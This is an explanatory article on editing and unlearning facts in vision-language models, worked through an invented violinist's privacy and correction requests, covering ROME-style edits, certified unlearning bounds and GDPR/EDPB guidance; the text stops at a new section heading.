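# Editing and Unlearning Knowledge in Vision-Language Models: How Far Facts Can Be Corrected, Controlled and Removed

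## Vision-language models and three things one may want to do with a fact

A vision-language model (VLM), also called a multimodal large language model, is a neural network that takes an image and text, usually a question, and answers in text. Many questions people ask these models cannot be answered from the picture alone. A photograph of a glacier does not show which country the glacier is in, so a model that names the country is using something it learned in training. What it learned may be wrong, out of date, or something a person in a photograph would rather keep private.

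Two techniques deal with such facts after training. Knowledge editing changes the model, or a memory attached to it, so that the model gives a specified new answer to chosen inputs and keeps its old answers to other inputs. Machine unlearning changes the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data. The two techniques have different origins, and neither was first developed for VLMs.

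### From photograph to answer

The usual VLM has three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each patch. A language model, the same kind of network that runs a text chatbot, writes the answer. It works on tokens (words or fragments of words), each of which also has an embedding. The encoder's embeddings are in the wrong format for the language model, so a small network between the two, called a projector, converts them. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) explains that the language model receives the converted patches together with the embedded question and treats the patches exactly as it treats tokens. The picture therefore acts as a series of extra tokens that don't correspond to any actual words.

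The parts can differ greatly in size. In the system that Lee and colleagues built, the encoder has about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets), the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. They trained only the projector. The language model had been a text-only model, so nearly everything such a system can output about the pictured person's life must come from text. Other developers train all the parts. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the developers of Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available VLM, first trained the encoder alone, then trained the encoder, projector and language model together on questions about images. In such a model, a fact may have come from a captioned photograph, and it is harder to say which part holds it.

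Some models do not follow this design. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes native models, which are trained on images and text together from the start, from cross-attention models, in which the language model receives the encoder's output through additional blocks in its own layers.

### Recognising someone and knowing something about them

Suppose a user uploads a picture of Tom Cruise and asks where this actor is from. Venhoff and colleagues describe this task as two hops, in which the model first identifies the person from the image patches and then recalls a fact about him. If the user types "Where is Tom Cruise from?" instead, the question already names him, so the model only has to make the second hop.

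A vision-language model can therefore be asked for the same fact through an image, through text, or through both. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) compares these, with Stonehenge as one of its cases. A question with the same right answer can show a photograph of Stonehenge and ask about "the image" without naming the monument, name the monument and supply a meaningless image such as random pixels, or give both the photograph and the name.

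A model may answer a question about something correctly when given its name but wrongly when shown only its picture. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) use this difference to sort a model's errors. They first test recognition by asking whether the picture shows a named thing, once with the correct name and three times with wrong names of the same type. The model counts as recognising the thing only if it answers yes to the correct name and no to all the others. They then ask the factual question with the photograph and no name. If the answer is wrong, they ask again with the name written out and the photograph still in place. If the answer is now right, the model had the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture, and they label the case an unrecallable fact. If it is wrong again, they label it an unknown fact. This second label is somewhat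 broad, since it covers a model that has firmly learned something false as well as one that has learned nothing. Vo and colleagues warn that the labels describe how a model behaves under these tests and do not establish a cause.

Anyone who wants to correct an answer needs to know which hop went wrong. *MC-MKE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for editing VLMs, splits a fact about a pictured thing into two hops, one from the image to an entity and one from that entity to something true of it, such as the team a footballer plays for. It calls an error in the first hop misrecognition and an error in the second misreading. In its example of repairing the wrong hop, a model mistakes Lionel Messi in a photograph for his fellow footballer Alexis Mac Allister, and so reports that the man plays for Liverpool. An edit then changes Mac Allister's team to Inter Miami, which is Messi's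 team. The model now answers correctly about the photograph, but it still cannot tell the two men apart, and the edit has added a falsehood about Mac Allister.

### Where editing and unlearning come from

Research on editing began because retraining is expensive. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, studied how to correct a network's mistake on one input without changing its behaviour on others, and tested their method on image classifiers and translation systems. Later that year Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, studied the same problem for facts in text-only language models. A model may have learned that Eliud Kipchoge holds the marathon world record, which becomes false when somebody runs faster. Correcting this in a database takes one changed entry, but a language model spreads each fact over many weights,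 and each weight affects many facts. Zhu and colleagues also suggested using edits to protect privacy, by overwriting sensitive information that a model had memorised by accident, so the idea of removing facts through editing is about as old as fact editing.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) extended editing to VLMs in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, which opens with the example of a model that mistakes a barrier for a ladder. They point out that a VLM's wrong answer may originate in the vision part, the language part or the two acting together, so an editor has to choose where to intervene. Editing algorithms differ considerably in how they make the change, and some leave the weights unchanged.

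Unlearning began with people who wanted their data removed. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) gave the field its name and argued that systems should be able to forget a piece of data along with its lineage, meaning whatever the system had derived from it. The motives included privacy and security, because an attacker who slips crafted examples into an anomaly detector's training data damages the detector until it forgets them. The legal climate also helped, as the European Union's top court had affirmed a "right to be forgotten" in search results in 2014. By that October, Google had removed more than 170,000 links, according to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*.

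Researchers still judge unlearning against the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the deleted data. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) applied this standard after UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people, emailed a member of the research team. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers were no longer to use their data. Deleting rows from a file is easy, but models may already have been trained on them. Ginart, Guan and colleagues therefore required that, after a deletion, a model should look as if it had learned only from the remaining participants. Retraining meets this requirement by construction, and unlearning methods try to produce a similar model with less computation. The team developed its own methods for a procedure that sorts data points into clusters, which is much simpler than a VLM.

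In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) observe that people now use "unlearning" to mean either removing the effect of training data from a model or keeping certain content out of its output. They place most unlearning methods for generative models, along with model editing, in the second category. They also note that lawyers and researchers still disagree over whether the European right to erasure applies to trained models.

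### One violinist, three requests

An invented example illustrates these distinctions. Suppose a VLM recognises the violinist Elna Torvander from either her photograph or her name. When asked about her, it wrongly answers that she is a cellist and correctly answers that she comes from Ystad, a small town in Sweden, which she would like to keep private.

The first request is to correct the model so that it says she plays the violin. We have assumed that the model recognises her, so the fault is in the factual link, and the model gives the wrong answer whether the user shows her face or types her name. If the model had instead confused her with a cellist from the same orchestra, the image link would need repair, and changing the model's knowledge of either woman's instrument would repeat the Messi mistake.

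The second request is suppression, meaning that the model should stop giving the name of the town. It may answer "I don't know", or a filter outside the model may block the word before it reaches the user. Suppression does not require removing the fact from the weights. Google's removal of links was also suppression, since the pages could stay online.

Deletion is a stricter goal, because afterwards nobody should be able to recover the town from the model, however they word the question and even if they can inspect or retrain the weights. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (Tan and Gong, 2025) explains that this is hard to confirm because a model may not name something when asked directly but still reveal it through indirect reasoning or through what it recognises in a picture. A model that no longer contains the town and one that has only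 learned to withhold it can give identical answers.

European data-protection law has counterparts for two of the three requests. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected (Article 16) and, on certain grounds, a right to have personal data erased (Article 17). Both articles concern the organisation that holds the data and do not describe what should happen inside a neural network.

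Unlearning differs from deletion because it can succeed while the model can still produce the fact. Suppose the developer finds three documents that give Torvander's home town and retrains the model from scratch without them, but misses a fourth, the caption under an old picture of a school orchestra. The influence of the three documents is gone, as unlearning requires, but the model can still name Ystad. Even if the fourth document were also removed, the model might infer the town from other things it has learned about her. Bogen and colleagues make the same point with an example in which a retrained model infers a person's health status from the records of similar people and a few details in the prompt.

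Unlearning also requires specifying what the model should keep. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, argue that a VLM should forget the private information linked to a face but keep its ability to describe the face, which the user can see anyway. A model that has forgotten Torvander's home town should still report that the woman in the picture has dark hair and is holding a bow. For their benchmark, FIUBench, they paired 400 synthetic faces with made-up addresses, health records and criminal histories, trained a VLM on questions and answers about them, and then applied unlearning methods to a few of the identities. Because the people are fictitious, the researchers know that the model's information about them came from this training.

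### Which questions, and which data

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. In its example, which comes from text-only models, an edit updates the model's answer for who is British prime minister to Boris Johnson. The scope includes different wordings of that question. It also includes "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM", even though the correct answer does not contain Johnson's name.

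When an edit corrects which instrument Torvander plays, the edit scope includes questions about her instrument that use other photographs of her, other wordings, or her name with no photograph. It also includes "Is Elna Torvander a cellist?" and, less obviously, a question about which clef she usually reads. The scope excludes her home town and the instruments of real cellists. It also excludes a picture in which she is holding a colleague's cello as a joke, so if the user asks what is in her hands, the answer is still a cello.

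Suppressing the town also has a scope, but its boundaries are unclear. It clearly covers "Where did she grow up?", but the request doesn't specify whether it covers "Which country is she from?" or "Which stretch of coast did she know as a child?", so somebody has to decide. In any case, the model should still be able to answer "Where is Ystad?"

Unlearning starts from training examples instead. The forget set holds the examples whose influence should be removed, such as the school-orchestra caption and an interview in which Torvander talks about home. The retain set holds the examples whose influence should stay, including other pictures of her, material about other musicians and everything else about Ystad. In FIUBench, Ma and colleagues split the data by person, so all the questions about a given face belong to the same set. Torvander's case is more awkward because, if the interview also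 mentions her violin, putting it in the forget set removes the influence of one of the few documents that name her instrument correctly.

Torvander could hardly draw up the forget set herself. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in text-only models, where someone asks that a model stop reproducing a song or a book without knowing which documents, quotations and near-copies in the training data are responsible. Tan and Gong consider people who have no access to the training data at all. In their example, a car manufacturer wants a model to stop recognising a discontinued sedan, and whoever carries out the request has to collect new pictures of the car to stand in for the originals. Torvander's stand-in forget set would consist of photographs of her and newly written questions about her home town. Such a set can guide a change to the model,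 but it was never in the training data, so it cannot be removed from it.

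## Deciding what counts as success: the guarantees of editing and of unlearning

Suppose the developer in Torvander's case has acted on her requests. The model now says that she plays the violin, and it no longer names Ystad. Whether these changes count as success depends on what the new model is compared with. An edit is judged against the old model and a list of chosen answers. For unlearning, the comparison is with the model that training would have produced without the forget set, which usually does not exist.

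### The two goals written out

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, write the goal of editing as a rule with two branches. Their paper concerns text-only models, but an input x can just as well be a photograph with a question. Let f₀ be the old model, f* the edited one, and y* the answer that the developer has chosen for x. Then:

- f*(x) = y* for every x inside the edit scope;
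- f*(x) = f₀(x) for every x outside it.

If x is a photograph of Torvander with the question "What does she play?", y* is "the violin". A question about the population of Ystad is outside the scope, so the edited model should give the same figure as the old model, even if that figure is wrong.

Unlearning has no y*. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define it using the training data D, a forget set F within D, and the retain set R, which is the rest of D. The starting weights and the order of the examples vary between training runs, so training on R twice produces two somewhat different models. The reference for unlearning is therefore the probability distribution over models trained on R. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow that distribution, and approximate if their distribution is within a stated distance of it. Researchers may measure that distance on the weights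 or on the answers to a set of prompts. Yoon and colleagues accept many such measures, provided that the reference is always retraining on R.

Editing and unlearning therefore have different goals for every kind of input. An edit inserts a chosen answer, whereas an unlearned model should answer as retrained models do, so if most of them guess Malmö, it should too. On unrelated questions, an edit should preserve the old model's behaviour, but an unlearned model should lose whatever it gained from the forget set. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. If the retrained reference is worse at mathematics in general, the unlearned model should be worse too, even though keeping the skill might make a better product.

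### What ε and δ allow

One widely used distance between the two distributions comes from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish results computed from people's data without exposing any one person. Take any event, meaning any property that a model may or may not have. Let q be its probability among retrained models and p its probability among unlearned ones. The two kinds of model are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every event,

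e^(−ε) · (q − δ) ≤ p ≤ e^ε · q + δ.

*The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for image classifiers. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ adds a small fixed allowance. If both are zero, p must equal q, which is exact unlearning.

Let the event be that the model answers "Ystad" when a user shows it a certain photograph of Torvander and asks where she grew up. Suppose that 20% of retrained models do this, because they still have some clues or guess well. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the upper limit is 1.105 × 0.20 + 0.001, or about 0.222, and the lower limit is 0.905 × (0.20 − 0.001), or about 0.180. An unlearning method violates the bound if the model still names Ystad half the time. It also violates the bound if the model never names Ystad, since zero is below 0.180 and such silence would distinguish the model from one that never read about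 Torvander.

The allowance δ matters most for rare events. If only 5 in 10,000 retrained models would give her street address, the upper limit for unlearned models is about 16 in 10,000, three times as many. If no retrained model would give it, one unlearned model in a thousand still may. A large ε makes the bound nearly empty. With ε = 3, the event that had probability 0.20 may have any probability from about 0.01 to 0.96 after unlearning. (The upper end comes from applying the bound to the opposite event, that the model does not say "Ystad".)

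The definition is attractive because it covers everything anyone can compute from the model. If the models are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, so are their answers, their confidence scores and the results of training them further. Hsu and colleagues show that this protection weakens for inputs that an attacker has altered to suit one particular model, a problem covered in a later section.

Experiments can hardly establish such a bound for a VLM. Estimating the probability of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.011, half the distance to the upper limit, would require about 1,300 retrained models. The guarantee has to come from how the developer trains the model or from a proof.

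### Exact unlearning and certificates

Retraining on R from scratch is exact by construction. A developer can reduce the compute this takes by preparing for deletion before training starts. Tan and Gong credit Bourtoule and colleagues' 2021 work with bringing exact unlearning to deep networks for image classification. That method splits the training data into shards, say ten, and trains a separate model on each. The ten models then vote on how to classify a picture. If someone withdraws a photograph from the fourth shard, the developer deletes it and retrains only the fourth model, because the other nine were not trained on it. The resulting group of models has the same distribution as one trained without the photograph from the start, and producing it takes roughly a tenth of the compute needed to retrain all ten.

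Sharding saves less retraining as the forget set spreads over more shards. Torvander's caption and her interview are probably in different shards, and a much-quoted fact may be in all ten. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, which usually lowers accuracy. For a VLM, the developer would have to train and store ten complete language models and combine their votes on every word. Sharding only the last stage of training takes less computation but covers only what the model learned in that stage. In the system that Lee and colleagues built, a developer could easily train ten small projectors, but if the text-only language model had already learned a home town, deleting any of the shards would not remove it.

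Certified approximate unlearning replaces retraining with a calculation and a proof. Hsu and colleagues name Guo and colleagues (2020) among the first to certify unlearning by the (ε, δ) bound, in work that began with linear classifiers. Such a certificate typically needs an estimate of the weights that retraining would have reached, a proof that the estimate is off by at most some gap, and enough random noise to hide that gap. By a standard formula, Gaussian noise is sufficient if its standard deviation is √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε times the gap. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, this is about 38 times the gap, on every weight. A small model with a tiny gap can tolerate that much noise. Over the 50 million weights of Lee and colleagues' projector, the smallest part of their system, the noise would move the weights by a total distance of about 270,000 times the gap.

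Some researchers instead bound the Rényi divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. A Rényi bound of r at order α converts into the usual (ε, δ) bound with ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). For example, r = 0.03 at order 100 gives an ε of about 0.10 when δ is 0.001.

Hsu and colleagues point out that both kinds of certificate assume that the training loss has a single minimum or that training settles into a single stable distribution. Large neural networks do not have a single minimum. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the weights but not what the network computes, so enormous numbers of settings are equally good. There is therefore no single set of retrained weights to estimate. The bound on the gap also relies on a bowl-shaped loss surface, which linear classifiers can have but VLMs do not.

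The definition also assumes that the developer can say what training on R would have involved. A company that joins one firm's image encoder to another's language model may not know what either was trained on. The definition further assumes that F is part of D, so if the forget set is a stand-in made of new photographs, there is no retrained reference and nothing to certify.

Hsu and colleagues describe a more practical approach, which checks whether a chosen quantity that an attacker might compute from a model has a similar distribution for unlearned and retrained models. The quantity could be accuracy on the forget set, the success of an attack that guesses whether an example was in the training data, or the number of training rounds needed to relearn the forget set. This approach is feasible for complex models, but it supports a claim only about the chosen quantity.

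### Is unlearning a kind of editing?

If certificates are out of reach for VLMs, it is tempting to define unlearning in a way that existing tools can satisfy. Li and colleagues argue that unlearning is a special case of editing, in which the new answer is empty. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Editing and unlearning both leave the model's answers unchanged outside a chosen set of inputs.
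2. Inside that set, unlearning requires that the model no longer give the old answer.
3. A successfully unlearned model should behave as the original model does when it meets something it has never seen, and developers train chat models to admit ignorance in that situation.
4. "I don't know" can therefore stand for the empty answer, and an editing method can take it as its target.
5. So an edit with this refusal target performs unlearning.

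Li and colleagues go on to test editing methods in this way on text-only models, and the section on deleting facts by editing covers the results. The argument has a weakness. If unlearning requires only that the old answer disappear, the conclusion follows, but a model that names the wrong town would also have unlearned Ystad. The appeal to how a model treats unseen material is meant to exclude such results. It also introduces a stricter standard, since a model that has never seen the data is just the retrained reference, and Li and colleagues themselves write that unlearning should ideally approximate retraining. Under that standard, the edit succeeds only if retrained models would refuse to answer, and the argument does not show that they would. Yoon and colleagues note that a retrained model may instead produce a plausible falsehood, because it lacks the evidence that would have corrected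 it.

The claim that both techniques leave other answers unchanged also fails under the stricter standard. The model that lost some of its mathematical skill along with the unauthorised solutions has unlearned correctly by that standard, even though its answers have changed on problems outside the forget set.

The developer who missed the school-orchestra caption might find that 95% of retrained models still answer "Ystad". A correctly unlearned model must then usually answer "Ystad" too. With the same ε and δ as before, it may fail to do so at most about 5.6% of the time. A model edited to say "I don't know" fails every time, so the edit is wrong as unlearning, though Torvander would prefer it. Yoon and colleagues accept that correct unlearning can leave the answer in place. They think a model that learned a fact from data it was allowed to use should be able to state it, and that anyone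 who still wants silence is asking for a policy about outputs.

In another case the retrained model would refuse, and so does the edited model, but the edited model's weights still encode the town. This is clearest when the editing method stores its change in a memory beside the network and leaves the original weights alone, because removing the memory brings back the answer "Ystad". Whether the edit counts as approximate unlearning then depends on how one measures the distance between the edited and retrained models. They may give identical answers to a fixed list of questions even though their weights are far apart, and further training or an inspection of their internal states may reveal the difference. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that for large models nobody has the retrained weights, so only behaviour can be compared in practice. That is no reason to treat a fixed list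 of questions as sufficient, since researchers can test behaviour much more thoroughly.

Yoon and colleagues show the difference by writing down what each technique minimises. The formula for an edit has one term that makes the replacement answer likely and another that keeps the model's behaviour close to the original on a chosen set of other inputs. The formula for a refusal includes a term that makes a stock phrase likely. Neither formula refers to the retrained model. Editing towards an empty answer is therefore a method of suppression. In favourable cases it may produce a model close to the retrained one, but the only way to find out is to compare the two.

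### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" and should reserve it for matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They sort much of the other work called unlearning into methods that lower the probability of certain outputs, scramble the model's internal representations of a topic, edit facts, train refusals, or filter inputs and outputs without changing the weights. They consider these methods useful and object only to the guarantee that the term implies.

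Their evidence comes from text-only models and mostly concerns how benchmarks score them. TOFU, a benchmark built on fictitious facts, includes a retrained model and compares how much probability each model gives to correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Several later papers used TOFU but dropped the retrained model and counted an unlearned model as successful if it failed to reproduce the answers. RWKU, which covers real-world knowledge, has no retrained model. WMDP scores a model by how badly it does on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. With such scoring, a model that refuses everything can look better than the retrained reference, which would still get some answers partly right.

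An appendix extends the definitions to multimodal models. Each training example pairs inputs in one or more media with a response, and the forget set is a subset of these examples. The mathematics does not change, so the unlearned model must still follow the distribution of models retrained on the remaining data, exactly or within a stated distance. Testing does have to change, because a model may stop answering a question about a picture and still reveal the fact in a caption, or when the user types the name. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend probes with reworded visual questions, with text alone, with images alone, and across media. They compare each result with the retrained reference. Some influence of the forget set remains if the model does something that the reference cannot do. If it fails at something the reference can do, the developer has controlled the output beyond what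 deletion requires. The appendix reports no experiments on VLMs.

Under this definition, the forget set consists of whole examples. For a request like Torvander's, it can include the orchestra photograph together with its caption, but the definition doesn't cover a request to remove the caption and keep the photograph unless the developer stored the two separately.

Yoon and colleagues respond to the complaint that nobody can retrain a frontier model for every request by arguing that a definition may be right even when it is hard to satisfy, and that researchers can use a substitute if they disclose it. They can use the last version of the model saved before the forget set entered training, or repeat only the training stage in which it entered. These substitutes are manageable for benchmarks such as FIUBench, whose fictitious people enter only at a late stage. Neither helps much with a real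 violinist whose photographs were in the data from the beginning.

By contrast, Tan and Gong propose that people should be able to make requests of large general-purpose models by naming a piece of knowledge or a capability, with or without any training data. This suits people who cannot see the data, such as the car manufacturer in their example. The requester would not need to supply a retain set, and there would be no retrained reference. In their illustration, knowledge forms a hierarchy, so someone could ask a model to forget the dog breed Pointer but still recognise dogs.

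They tried this on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP learns from images and text but does not write answers, so it is related to the VLMs discussed here but is not one of them. They aimed to remove particular classes of car and dog while preserving the broader categories and the other classes. Existing unlearning methods could be applied to the task, but Tan and Gong judged that their performance left room for improvement.

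They acknowledge the limits of their definition. Knowledge has no agreed unit, its boundaries are vague, and there is no principled way to measure whether it has been removed. For example, a request to forget a public figure doesn't specify whether the model should also forget the person's works and deeds. Yoon and colleagues use the same difficulty to support their own position. They ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Someone has to decide this, because the training data do not settle it.

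The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Tan and Gong still want deletion by data for people who withdraw consent, and Yoon and colleagues would tolerate "unlearning" as an umbrella term if authors added qualifiers tied to definite guarantees. They disagree about whether a goal with no reference model should be called unlearning. Yoon and colleagues have the better case when a researcher reports a result, because without a reference a reader cannot tell whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped expressing it. Tan and Gong describe more accurately what people ask for. Torvander, for example, wants the model not to know where she comes from, and she does not care which documents it learned this from.

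### What European law asks of a trained model

Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must erase personal data without undue delay if one of several grounds applies. *Right of deletion*, a page from Spain's tax authority, the Agencia Tributaria, lists these grounds, including that the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis exists. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists exceptions, including processing necessary for freedom of expression, scientific research or legal claims. Torvander's right to erasure is therefore not automatic, and it might be contested for the interview in which she talked about home.

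*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is the fullest official treatment of trained models. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to make national authorities apply the regulation consistently, wrote it at the Irish authority's request. The board holds that a model that stores weights instead of records may still contain personal data, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. Authorities should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and if it is, the regulation does not apply to its operation.

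A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, which may be more extensive for a public model than for one that only employees can reach. Some models fail from the outset, including any designed to supply personal data from their training when a user asks about a specific person. A VLM sold as a way to identify people in photographs would seem to be one of these.

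This test matches neither of the formal goals. A model retrained without three of the four documents has unlearned them perfectly, yet a user can still obtain "Ystad" with one question. An edit towards "I don't know" may deal with ordinary queries, but the EDPB says that authorities should also consider direct access to the model, and that measures on outputs may do nothing against direct extraction. Replacing Ystad with a false town does not obviously help either, because the board treats inaccurate inferences about a person as personal data too. Of the three goals in Torvander's case, deletion comes closest to what the test requires, but it may still be hard to prove, because the board accepts resistance to well-known attacks as evidence about those attacks only.

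Anonymity, however, determines whether the regulation applies to a model. In its opinion, the board does not specify what a developer must do to the weights when one person invokes Article 17. It lists unlearning as one of several optional safeguards. A developer who relies on "legitimate interest" as the legal basis for using people's data must weigh that interest against those people's interests. The developer may improve the balance by letting them report memorised data and then assessing unlearning techniques, or by using techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" after training. The board mentions removal and suppression together and does not declare either equivalent to erasure.

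It is more definite about models whose developers processed data unlawfully. Authorities may impose a fine, restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the offending part of the dataset. If that is not possible, they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided the measure is proportionate. In judging proportionality, they may take into account that the developer could retrain the model, and they may consider whether a measure is technically and financially feasible.

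The board has since issued two relevant drafts for public comment. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted in July 2026, mention measures against memorisation and regurgitation among the safeguards developers can offer. The board asked for comments on the other draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), by 30 October 2026. The regulation itself may also change. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by a privacy campaign group, reports that EU member states have approved an amendment that the group regards as a massive loophole for AI companies.

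A case about a church register bears on what "erasure" means. *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase a man's baptism data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a man wants a Belgian diocese to erase the record of his baptism. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice concluded that crossing out an entry is not erasure if people can still read it. The opinion does not concern AI, and the court had not ruled when Rijo wrote in October 2026. If the court agrees, it will be harder for a developer to claim erasure when a model refuses to name Ystad but the town can still be read from its weights.

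## Making an edit in a vision-language model

To correct Torvander's instrument, the developer starts with one picture, one question and the new answer, then decides which part of the model to change and how to compute the change. Some methods train a restricted set of weights on this example. Others calculate a new weight matrix from a formula, and a third group trains a second network in advance to generate the changes. A fourth group leaves the weights alone and stores the edit in a memory beside the model, with a test that determines when to use it. Nearly all of these methods were first developed for text-only models.

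### Fine-tuning under a constraint

The obvious method is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on the new example. But training on one example does nothing to keep the rest of the model's knowledge intact, so Zhu and colleagues, in their 2020 work on modifying memories, limited how far any single weight could move. This limit also makes the edit itself less likely to succeed. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) compared both versions on 10,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a text-only model. Unrestricted fine-tuning of one layer produced the new answer 99.6% of the time, and the constrained version 92.3%.

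LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts the form of the change instead of its size. It freezes a weight matrix, trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the frozen one. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, but a LoRA update of rank 8 has only 65,536. The developer can store the update separately, which makes it easy to remove. Neither constraint confines the change to the edit scope, so a small or low-rank change can still alter the answers to many questions outside it.

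Published results for fine-tuning VLMs vary widely. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the last language layer of BLIP-2, an early open VLM, on MMEdit, the benchmark they built in 2023. Reliability, the share of edited examples that get the new answer, was 58%. Multimodal locality, the share of unrelated picture questions whose answers stay the same, was 3%. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DualEdit*, fine-tuned the language part of the same model on the same benchmark and report 25% reliability and 90% locality. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models*, reached 100% reliability on their own benchmark. The likeliest explanation is the amount of training, since a few small steps change too little to correct the error, while many large steps correct it but also overwrite unrelated knowledge. A claim that an editor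 beats fine-tuning therefore means little without the training settings.

### A fact as a key and a value

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), introduced by Meng and colleagues, replaces training with a calculation based on a particular view of how a language model recalls facts. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each token separately. The MLP expands the token's current state into a longer list of numbers, k, then multiplies k by a matrix W and adds the result, v = Wk, to the token's state. Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table in which k is the key and v the value. At the last token of "Elna Torvander", the key identifies her and the value carries what the model associates with her, including the cello. To edit a fact about her, ROME changes W so that the same key produces a new value.

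The procedure has three steps:

1. To find the key, run the model on her name preceded by various short random texts, record k at the last token of the name each time, and take the average.
2. To find the new value, leave the weights fixed and search for a vector that makes the model answer "the violin" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model completes "Elna Torvander is a", so that it does not lose track of what sort of thing she is. (In this case the penalty partly works against the edit, because "cellist" is one of the completions that ought to change.)
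3. Change W so that the key produces the new value.

The formula for the third step is

W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

W is the old matrix and W' the new one. The key k* from step 1 and the value v* from step 2 are both written as columns, so v* − Wk* is the difference between the new value and the old. The raised T turns a column into a row. C summarises the other keys that the layer receives. It equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are a large sample of those keys, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. The numerator is a column times a row, so it is a matrix of rank one, and the denominator is a single number. Of all the matrices that turn k* into exactly v*, W' changes the values of the sampled keys least, measured by squared error.

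A case with two dimensions can be worked by hand. Let C be the identity matrix, W = [[2,0],[0,1]], k* = (1,0) and v* = (0,3). The old value is Wk* = (2,0), so the difference is (−2,3). The denominator is 1. Multiplying the column (−2,3) by the row (1,0) gives [[−2,0],[3,0]], and adding this to W gives

W' = [[0,0],[3,1]].

The key (1,0) now produces (0,3), as intended, and the key (0,1) still produces (0,1). The edit also changes the value of a third key, (0.6,0.8), from (1.2,0.8) to (0,2.6), although that key was not part of the request.

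The formula shows why. Any other key k receives the fraction (k*ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) of the change made to k*. For the key (0,1) this fraction is 0, and for (0.6,0.8) it is 0.6. If the model represents another string player with a key that overlaps Torvander's, part of the edit will also apply to that player. The same overlap lets the edit work for reworded questions about Torvander, which have keys close but not identical to k*, so an edit that carries over to rewordings also risks affecting other players.

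C changes how the disturbance is divided among other keys. If nine of ten sampled keys are (1,0) and one is (0,1), then C = [[9,0],[0,1]]. For an edit at k* = (1,1), the common key receives 0.1 of the change and the rare key 0.9, whereas each would receive half if C were the identity matrix. ROME thus protects frequent material at the expense of rare material, such as facts about a little-known violinist's colleagues.

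In a VLM, the user may show a photograph and never type the name, so there is no name token to take the key from. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) introduces MultEdit, a method that takes the key from the words that refer to the picture. In "What does this woman play?", it takes the key at the last token of "this woman", after the model has read the image. Its update is W + (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ/(λ + k*ᵀk*), which is ROME's formula with C as the identity matrix and a small number λ added to the denominator to limit the change. With the paper's λ of 0.01, the key in the worked example would produce about (0.02, 2.97) instead of (0, 3).

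Basu and colleagues applied MultEdit to about 450 questions that the VLM LLaVA had answered wrongly. Editing one layer raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82, and to 0.76 for reworded questions. Accuracy on unrelated picture questions fell by 1.5 percentage points. The probability reached 0.83 on facts about obscure landmarks. Each edit took its key from a picture with a question. When a user types "Torvander" instead of supplying a picture, the key comes from a different token with different context before it, and the edit carries over only as far as the two keys overlap.

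### Thousands of edits in one matrix

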